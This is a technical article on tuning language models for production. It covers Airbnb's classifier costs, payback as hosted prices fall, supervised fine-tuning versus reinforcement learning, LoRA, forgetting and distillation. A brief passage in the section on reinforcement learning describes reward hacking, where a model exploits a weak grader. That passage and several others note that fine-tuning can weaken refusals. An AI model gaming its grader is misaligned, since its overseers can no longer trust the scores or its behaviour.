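In November 2026, Gibson and Elmalaha measured the quality and cost of a tuned model on a production task at Airbnb, which screens what users write for violations of its policy on pricing and payment transparency. The classifier handles thousands of requests a minute and has to answer within 200 milliseconds, because the text can't be published until it does. A false alarm blocks legitimate content.

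The researchers fine-tuned Gemma4-E2B, a Google model with 2 billion effective weights, on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples. They compared it with untuned open-weight models and hosted models on 10,000 separate examples. All the models initially received the same prompt of about 400 words. The tuned model and the other open-weight models ran on a single RTX PRO 6000.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags):

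F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Fine-tuning raised Gemma4-E2B's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.88. The tuned model's median response time was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of its answers arrived within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had median times of about 900 milliseconds and sometimes took several seconds, so both were too slow for this job regardless of price.

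A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms raised the scores of the hosted text-generating models by one to three points, to roughly the tuned model's level. It also increased the frontier models' costs by 20–40% and slowed them further. The models fast enough for Airbnb improved only modestly and remained far behind the tuned model. Prompting alone would therefore have given good enough quality for a team that can wait a second for an answer.

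At thousands of requests a minute, the hosted frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the single GPU. They were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or about 0.7 to 1.3 million a month. The calculation used public list prices from October 2026, which large customers can often negotiate down. It also assumed that 71% of input tokens qualified for the discount some vendors give on repeated text. That share was higher than Airbnb saw in practice, so the assumption favoured the hosted models.

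Gibson and Elmalaha work at Airbnb and built the system they tested. Their scoring also slightly favours it. The tuned model returns a probability, which the researchers converted to true or false using the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the test examples. Most hosted models returned only true or false, so there was no cut-off to adjust. The advantage is probably small with 10,000 examples, and the researchers report that other measures ranked the models almost identically.

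The cost comparison has a bigger gap, because it covers only serving and omits the cost of the training examples, the training itself and the engineers who maintain Airbnb's internal fine-tuning framework. If a team spends $1,500 a month on the GPU and another $3,500 on upkeep, its fixed cost more than triples, and the break-even volume rises from 15–30 requests a minute to 50–100. A backup GPU would raise the break-even volume further.

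The result also depends on which hosted model the team would otherwise use. In the benchmark, the most accurate untuned model that answered in under 100 milliseconds was Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of writing text. It was less accurate than the tuned model but cost only about five times as much as the GPU at Airbnb's volume. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) puts Jev's price at $0.04 per 1,000 decisions on its own test. At that price, a $1,600 GPU breaks even only at about 900 requests a minute. A team that finds Jev accurate enough has much less reason to train.

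### Payback when hosted prices fall

The break-even volume shows whether a tuned model is cheaper to run each month. The payback time shows how long those savings take to cover the initial cost:

payback in months = initial cost / (hosted bill − own running cost)

If a project costs $100,000 up front and $5,000 a month to run, using it to replace a hosted bill of $40,000 a month saves $35,000 a month and recovers the up-front cost in about 3 months. Recovering that cost would take about 7 months with a $20,000 monthly bill, and less than two weeks with Intercom's original monthly bill of $250,000.

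This calculation assumes that hosted prices stay the same, but the price of a given level of quality has been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on tests of mathematics, science and games for the research group Epoch AI. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of reaching 75% on a graduate-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

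If the $40,000 bill falls at that rate in monthly steps, the savings shrink quickly:

| Month | Hosted bill | Saving after $5,000 running cost | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| 2 | $32,300 | $27,300 | $62,300 |
| 3 | $26,100 | $21,100 | $83,400 |
| 4 | $21,100 | $16,100 | $99,500 |

The project recovers its initial cost after about 4 months, or about 5 if prices fall continuously instead of in steps. The total gain peaks at about $33,000 after ten months, because the hosted model would then cost less than the $5,000 the team spends on its own. At constant prices, the team would be $250,000 ahead by then. With the $20,000 bill, savings peak at about $46,000 after seven months and never cover the initial cost.

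The 13-fold figure is an average, and the rate varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the same trend, cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold on some benchmarks. The next table repeats the calculation at several rates.

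| Yearly fall in hosted prices | $40,000 bill | $20,000 bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 3.2-fold | 3.2 months | Never (savings peak at $90,000) |
| 4.7-fold | 3.4 months | Never ($70,000) |
| 13-fold | 4.0 months | Never ($46,000) |
| 75-fold | Never ($87,000) | Never ($30,000) |

The project with the $20,000 bill fails even if prices fall at the slowest of these rates. The one with the $40,000 bill succeeds unless prices fall extremely fast, which may happen if the task needs an ability that only the newest models have. A task that older models already do well is a safer candidate because most of the price drop has already happened.

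All these results assume that the team would keep switching to the cheapest hosted model of equal quality. Much of the fall in prices comes from new models that do the same work for less, so the trend can continue even if vendors don't cut the price of existing models. Each switch requires testing and often new prompts. The constant-price figures apply to a team that would have stayed with its old model at the old price.

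The calculation also assumes that equal benchmark scores mean equal quality on the team's own task. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks, none of which tests work like summarising customer conversations or screening listings. Prices for such tasks may have fallen faster or more slowly than estimated.

The team's own running cost is fixed at $5,000 in the example, but GPU prices can rise. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that Nebius raised its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026. A similar 17% rise on a GPU that costs $1,600 a month would add about $270 a month, which barely changes the payback time. The team could lower its costs by moving to a newer, smaller base model, but it would have to train and test again.

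Delay matters much more, because the 4-month figure assumes that the tuned model goes into service immediately. If the project takes three months to build and hosted prices fall 13-fold a year, the $40,000 bill will have dropped to about $21,000 by launch, and the project will never pay for itself.

The tuned model should be compared with the cheapest alternative that works, which may not be the model the team uses now. Nambiar's banking experiment changed prompts rather than weights and matched a frontier model at 7% of its serving cost. The method needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If it worked as well for this team, the $40,000 monthly bill would fall to $2,800 without any training, which is less than the tuned model costs to run.

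## Choosing between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The choice between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) depends mainly on what a team can supply. SFT needs good example answers, while RL needs a way to score answers that the model writes itself. RL usually takes much more compute, but in most published comparisons it does less damage to the model's other abilities.

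### The SFT loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. In SFT, the loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example answer:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 nats, so the last token accounts for 85% of the total and receives the largest correction.

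Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the tokens in its examples, which is useful if the last token is the right category label. But the training formula doesn't distinguish facts from choices of wording. If an example says "therefore" where the model would have written "so", training changes the weights even though the model had made no mistake. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that fitting such preferences can worsen a model's answers on earlier tasks, even when every example is correct. The proof covers a simple classifier that outputs one token, so it identifies a possible cause of forgetting in language models but doesn't establish how large the effect is.

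### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, a more precise copy of it, its gradient (which shows how to change it) and two running averages. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 112 gigabytes. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) similarly gives a figure of over 100 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the half-hour run in the earlier cost example would need at least two H100s for about 15 minutes each, at the same total price.

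A LoRA avoids most of this by training only A and B, the two thin matrices that make up its correction to the original matrix W:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter is 0.8% of the size of the full matrix at rank 16 and 3.1% at rank 64. Only the adapter's weights need gradients and running averages, so a rank-64 adapter adds roughly 3 or 4 gigabytes to the 14 that the 7-billion-weight model occupies.

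B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the team can add the correction to W, which keeps the model's original size and serving cost, or store it in a separate file so that one server can offer several adapters.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Work published after *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) suggests that adapters learn about as much as full fine-tuning on the datasets most teams have, and that they don't reliably forget less. The paper's title sums up the older view.

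Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* trained Llama and Qwen models using adapters of rank 1 to 512, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) for each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and reached the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

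Their figures can be used to check roughly whether an adapter is big enough. A weight can store about 2 bits, and a typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 44 million weights, so it can hold about 88 million bits. That is more than enough for 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, but not enough for a billion tokens. The check tends to overestimate the adapter size needed, because a model can learn a task without memorising its examples.

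Low-rank adapters can fall behind full fine-tuning when the dataset is large. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 maths and reasoning answers from a larger model, a rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on competition problems.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary business use. They work at Baseten, which tunes models for customers, and they fine-tuned nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customers' datasets. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. But the adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement, and they did as well or better on the customers' own measures of quality. Raising the adapters' rank helped up to about 64, but rank 32 was almost as good.

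A bad learning rate can easily make LoRA look worse than it is. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues put the ratio at about 33. A team that reuses its full fine-tuning settings may therefore wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) similarly found that several proposed improvements to LoRA performed about as well as the plain version once each had a suitable rate.

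The same problem complicates one of the clearest results against LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on sorting safe prompts from unsafe ones, with 15 runs of each. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But at the learning rate used, LoRA's validation score was 3.4 points below its best, while full fine-tuning's was only 0.2 below. Tuning the rate might therefore close the gap.

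Thinking Machines also got better results from adapting every layer than from adapting only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. An adapter on the other main layers did better than one on attention alone, even with nearly the same number of trained weights.

The claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning has held up poorly. When Thinking Machines trained its company assistant with a LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still got worse at following instructions. O'Neill and colleagues found that adapters and full fine-tuning damaged instruction following by similar amounts, and that the damage grew with repeated passes over the data. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was fully fine-tuned on one customer's support data, its score fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight. Loss on unseen examples was also lowest after about two passes.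 Replacing a repeated set of 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones cut that loss by an average of 16%, so collecting more examples is a better use of effort than training longer on the same ones.

Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning may differ even when their task scores match. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures. A team that switches from one method to the other should repeat its off-task and safety tests.

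### GRPO on one question

RL multiplies the loss on each of the model's own answers by a number called the advantage. In GRPO, this is how many standard deviations the answer's reward is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same question.

1. The model writes four answers. Three of them reach 408, and one reaches 398.
2. A program checks the final numbers and gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.
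3. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong one, in proportion to the advantage.
5. A limit keeps the model from changing too much on the strength of four samples. With a typical limit of 20%, a token in a correct answer that had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it gets no further push once it reaches 0.60.
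6. The updated model answers new questions, and the process repeats.

Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 correctly gets 340 for 17 × 20, but then gets 58 for 17 × 4. GRPO penalises both steps equally, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Over many samples, correct steps appear more often in successful answers, so their probability tends to rise.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common fixes to GRPO. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong 400-token answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer. This encourages long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. DAPO discards questions on which every answer gets the same reward, and lets the probability of promising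 tokens rise further in each update.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In RL, a reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is, while an SFT example can provide about one bit per token. RL makes up for this with many rollouts, or sampled answers. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used 32 rollouts for each of about 10,000 maths problems, which supplied at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek used 5.3 million rollouts to train its reasoning model R1-Zero.

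Under the cost assumptions from the previous section, 320,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each on an 8-billion-weight model take about 28 H100 hours to generate and 11 to train on. At $2.74 an hour, the RL run costs about $107. One SFT pass over 10,000 examples of the same length takes 20 minutes and costs 91 cents. RL is more than 100 times as expensive, although both costs are small compared with an engineer's salary. The cost rises quickly when the model has to reason at length; Yin and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

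Because RL provides so little information, it may need only a tiny adapter. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, nearly ten times the number of bits of information in the 320,000-rollout experiment. Thinking Machines found that even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning in RL on maths problems.

Yin and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. Its average score on six maths tests was 40.5% before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning with RL, 42.5% with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and still 40.5% at rank 1. But they used the same learning rate for all methods, and the only other rates they tried for LoRA were lower. If the best rate for LoRA really is ten times higher, their adapters may simply have learned too slowly. The results are also noisy, since rank 16 beat rank 32 by 1.4 points. Rank 16 or 32 is a sensible choice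 for RL, because it needs little more compute than rank 1.

### What reinforcement learning requires

RL works best when a program can reliably check the result, for example by comparing a number, running tests on code or matching a database record. A grader that accepts a wrong answer trains the model to give more like it. If the program in the multiplication example had accepted 398, all four answers would have earned the same reward, and the error would have gone uncorrected. The model produces many answers during training, so it is likely to find any weakness in the grader. Exploiting that weakness can sometimes lead to wider misalignment.

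RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds. With four answers per question, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets all four wrong on 96% of questions and learns nothing from them. At a 30% success rate, this happens on only about a quarter of questions. Sampling more answers helps, but even with 64 per question, the 1% model gets every answer wrong on 53% of questions. RL is a poor way to teach facts for the same reason, since a model that has never seen a company's documents can't guess their contents often enough to earn rewards. Teams often begin with a short round of SFT to teach the format and basic skill, then use RL to improve the model further.

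RL takes more engineering than SFT. An SFT run reads a fixed file of examples. At every step, an RL run has to generate answers, grade them, train on them and copy the new weights back to the program that generates answers. The generating and training programs can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and Thinking Machines includes a correction for this. If the task involves writing code or using other software, the team also needs a secure place to run the model's output thousands of times.

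RL can also fail with a method that works for SFT. *Learning Rate Matters* reports that a LoRA variant called PiSSA performed about as well as plain LoRA in ordinary fine-tuning. When Yin and colleagues used PiSSA for RL, the model's average score fell from 40.5% to 0.2%.

### *RL's Razor*

Apart from a higher task score, the strongest argument for using RL despite these drawbacks is that it seems to cause less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use.

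Both methods started from the same prompts. For SFT in maths and chemistry, larger models wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct result. For RL, they used GRPO with 64 answers per question, a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Since settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each achieved.

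Models trained with RL improved on the new task with barely any change in their scores on the unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing much of their earlier ability, most of all in maths. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a model to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm and then tested it on opening and closing drawers.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a small image classifier. Its task was to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "4" was a correct label for an image of an 8. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothes, which the classifier had also learned to recognise.

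The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on inputs from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in the classifier and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in the classifier, depending on the measure.

The digit task also shows why RL might stay closer to the original model. Suppose the original classifier, shown an even digit, gives a probability of 0.30 to "4", 0.15 to "8", 0.05 to "0" and 0.50 to odd digits. RL rewards all three even labels, so it tends to scale up their probabilities together, to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The model then always answers correctly, and its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. If the SFT examples label every even digit "0", the model has to give "0" a probability of 1. It also always answers correctly, but its divergence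 from the original is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of RL ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. Real neural networks don't fully meet these assumptions, so in practice the result is only a tendency.

They also used the classifier to check whether RL itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. They calculated which set of correct labels would change the model least, then trained on those labels with SFT. This caused even less forgetting than RL. On this account, SFT causes so much forgetting because its examples usually come from people or models that answer very differently from the model being trained.

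### *Retaining by Doing*

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on more models and counts loss of safety as a form of forgetting. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions and solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and the researchers again removed the wrong ones.

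The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall on five other tests: the two remaining tasks, a maths test and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
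| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT worked better for teaching instruction following, while GRPO worked far better for Countdown, where a program can easily check the answer. GRPO caused little forgetting in any of the six cases. By contrast, after SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero, compared with 42.0% after GRPO.

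These averages are encouraging for safety but not conclusive. An average loss of 3.4 points across five tests could come from a 17-point drop on one safety test and no change on the others, so a team should look at its safety scores separately.

### Fresh answers or the reward?

RL differs from SFT in several ways at once. In RL, the model learns from its own current answers, it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and a KL penalty often keeps it near its starting point. Both research groups tried removing these features one at a time.

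Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chemistry model with a form of RL that ignored wrong answers, which amounted to SFT on the correct answers the model was currently producing. The model forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. They also tried a method that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models, and the results resembled SFT's. So learning from mistakes wasn't what protected the model. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

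To limit forgetting, SFT on a model's own answers needs new answers generated as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the questions once, kept the correct answers and used them for two passes of SFT. The models still forgot a great deal. In one case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 28.9 when it learned from the larger model's answers. When they instead generated new answers before every pass, Qwen models matched or exceeded the task accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

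Thinking Machines saw the same effect without any reward. It used SFT to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own answers to general prompts, which should have changed nothing. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests that each small batch of answers is slightly unrepresentative, so training on it shifts the model a little, and the remaining answers no longer match what the model would write.

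In the blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, nrehiew found that a model scored 28.6% on a general coding test after SFT on a narrow code-editing task, compared with 32.0% for a model trained by RL. nrehiew then used the SFT model as the teacher in on-policy distillation. The student learned the editing task and scored 29.7% on general coding, slightly better than its teacher. That gain is too small to prove much with one model of each kind, but it fits the other results.

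Fresh answers thus seem to be the main protection against forgetting, while the reward determines what the model learns. But both research groups found that SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT. Forgetting seems to depend on whether the training answers lead the model to a nearby solution, and using the model's own current answers is a dependable way to find one.

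### Where later research disagrees

Several later results weaken the link between forgetting and KL divergence. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52 between the two across their smaller models, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. RL had lower divergence and less forgetting than SFT, but among the SFT models, larger divergence often didn't mean more forgetting.

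*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a different measure of how much a model's answers have changed. By that measure, a model trained by SFT and one trained by on-policy distillation had changed by almost exactly the same amount, but the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the kind of change matters as well as the amount.

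The prompts used to measure the change also matter. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on an old task can't change by more than the average of √(2 · KL), where the KL divergence is measured on prompts from that old task. For instance, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to 20 percentage points. The proof doesn't cover divergence measured on the new task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly points out that the usual KL penalty in RL covers only the new task's prompts, so it can prevent forgetting only if the old prompts are similar. A team training a model to read invoices, for example, will have no dangerous requests in its data, so a small divergence on that data is little evidence that the model still refuses them.

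*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports some direct evidence on safety. When researchers fine-tuned models on school maths with a range of settings, scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in SFT models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, so a team shouldn't rely on a larger model to limit these losses.

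The most direct challenge comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which compares on-policy and off-policy distillation and finds that the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the answers did. At equal rates, off-policy training usually caused slightly less forgetting. With forward KL as the loss, a low rate preserved earlier abilities without reducing accuracy on the new task. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower rate for SFT. It reduced forgetting, but their model then failed to reach the same accuracy, even after more passes. Lowering the rate takes so little effort that a team should try it before building an RL system to reduce forgetting.

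RL can cause forgetting too. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, forgetting began when the new task was very different from what the model already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines how a model can become less able to solve some questions within the task it is being trained on. Adding earlier successful answers back into the training data helped the model keep a wider range of solutions in maths and coding.

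### The methods compared

For most narrow tasks, SFT with a LoRA is the best first choice, because a team can learn within a day whether its examples are good enough. RL is worth the extra work when a program can check the answers and the model already succeeds some of the time, especially if SFT has stopped improving or causes too much forgetting. A useful compromise is to repeat SFT, each time on correct answers the model has just generated. This still needs a grader, but the team can generate the answers between training passes instead of at every step.

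| Method | Capability | Training and serving compute | Deployment complexity | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all weights | Learns well from good examples, including new facts and formats, but often forgets other abilities | Low training compute but high memory use; serving cost per token unchanged | Simple training; a full copy of the model for each task | Can weaken refusals along with other earlier behaviour |
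| SFT with a LoRA | Close to full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets; falls behind on very large ones | About a third less training compute and far less memory; serving cost per token unchanged if merged | Simple training; small files that can share a base model | Similar to full SFT, since an adapter doesn't reliably prevent forgetting |
| Repeated SFT on fresh, correct answers | Matched or beat ordinary SFT in tests on Qwen models, with little forgetting | Adds the cost of generating answers before each pass | Needs a grader and a generation step | Probably lower than ordinary SFT, if the grader is sound |
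| RL with GRPO | Strong when a program can check answers and the model sometimes succeeds; poor for new facts | Can take over 100 times the GPU hours of SFT; longer answers can raise serving cost | Needs a grader and a system that generates and trains at every step | Less forgetting on average across tests that included safety, but a flawed grader can teach harmful behaviour |

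## Distilling a large model into a smaller one

Distillation uses a larger model to train a smaller one. A team can use it when it has neither the example answers needed for SFT nor the grader needed for RL, but has access to a larger model that does the job well and is too expensive to serve.

### Off-policy distillation

Off-policy distillation is ordinary SFT when the student learns only from the text of the teacher's answers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning generated by its large model R1. The method works with any teacher whose text a team can collect.

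If the team can also record the teacher's token probabilities, the student can learn to match them. Suppose that at one point in a customer reply, the teacher gives "refund" a probability of 0.6 and "credit" 0.4. The text contains only one of these words, so a student trained on the text alone needs many similar examples to learn that both are acceptable. The probabilities show both options in a single example. Thinking Machines points out that training on the text and training on the probabilities have the same target on average, so the probabilities make each example more informative without changing what the student learns.

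Off-policy distillation is easy to organise because the teacher can write thousands of answers in parallel, and the team can discard the bad ones and reuse the rest for several students. But the returns diminish. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the student reached 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, its score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so each further point took more data than the last.

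Too much data on one skill can also damage others. In *ReAD*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled a 70-billion-weight Llama model into an 8-billion-weight one, training one ability at a time on 20, 80 or 150 million tokens. As expected, the abilities that improved most gained more from the first increase, which quadrupled the data, than from the second, which slightly less than doubled it. But harm to the other abilities kept growing, so a team should stop adding data when the target score levels off.

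*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that a capable teacher may write answers too long or complex for a small student, which can learn more from a smaller teacher's shorter reasoning. Students can also pick up a teacher's confident style without its accuracy, so the evaluation should test facts as well as how well an answer reads.

### Why errors compound in long answers

Off-policy distillation gives a student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so one mistake tends to lead to another. If a student has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake it can't recover from, it finishes a 100-token answer without one 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer 0.7% of the time. Off-policy distillation is therefore well suited to classifiers and short summaries, and less so to long reasoning or agents that take many steps.

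### On-policy distillation step by step

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, mistakes included. Thinking Machines' version works as follows:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, typically 64 prompts with four answers each, and the program records the probability the student gave each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the same answers and returns the probability it would have given each of those tokens. It writes nothing itself, so it can process a whole answer in one pass.
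3. The program subtracts one log probability from the other to get each token's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, as in RL.
5. The updated student answers new prompts, and the process repeats.

The advantage of a token is:

advantage = ln p_teacher(token | prompt and earlier tokens) − ln p_student(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

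Raising the average advantage is the same as lowering the reverse KL divergence, because the divergence at each position is the average of the opposite difference over the tokens the student might write:

KL(student‖teacher) = Σ p_student(token) · [ ln p_student(token) − ln p_teacher(token) ]

Take the earlier attempt at 17 × 24, where 340 is correct, 58 is the mistake and 398 is the resulting answer. If each number is one token, the scores might be:

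| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
| 58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| 398 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

GRPO would penalise all three tokens equally, but here nearly all the penalty falls on the mistake. The wrong final answer gets none because it follows from the earlier steps. Thinking Machines saw this in practice when a small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer.

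Distillation needs no grader or reference answers, so it can train a model to write summaries or customer replies, which a program can't easily check. However, the score measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, so the student will also copy the teacher's errors.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher also can't reward a fact or format that the student never writes. For this reason, Alibaba's Qwen team and Thinking Machines both started with off-policy distillation and then switched to on-policy distillation.

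On-policy distillation needs most of the software that RL does. A team that already runs RL with a KL penalty can switch with almost no new code by replacing the original model in the penalty with the teacher. Generating the student's text takes most of the training time, so extra scoring models add relatively little. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), using three scoring models instead of one lengthened each training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds.

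### The Qwen3 comparison

The best-known evidence for on-policy distillation comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team continued training an 8-billion-parameter model, already distilled off-policy, in two ways, using only maths and coding prompts.

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
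| With RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than RL on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. At $2.74 per GPU hour, it would cost about $4,900, compared with $49,000 for RL. These figures leave out the cost of creating the teacher, which was itself trained with RL. A team would have to pay that cost too unless it could download a finished teacher.

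The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The team measured the share of problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. RL left this share unchanged, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME'24 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME'25. This is weak evidence, because each test has only 30 problems and the gain is one problem per test.

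### Where the 9-fold and 30-fold savings come from

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with its own software. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the score of the model that had reached 60% on AIME'24 to 70%. Thinking Machines then estimated how much compute the same improvement would have taken with more off-policy distillation. The table gives the number of operations for each method in units of 10¹⁹.

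| Route from 60% to 70% | Teacher | Student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More off-policy distillation | 340 | 150 | 490 |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 | 8.2 | 16.6 |

The saving depends on which operations the team has to pay for:

- **The teacher's answers already exist.** Off-policy distillation costs only the student's 150 units, and 150 / 16.6 is about 9.
- **The team has to generate the answers.** Off-policy distillation costs the full 490, and 490 / 16.6 is about 30.
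- **The team counts GPU hours.** Scoring text is so much faster than writing it that the teacher's 8.4 units take little time. Leaving them out gives 150 / 8.2, or about 18, which matches the company's estimate.

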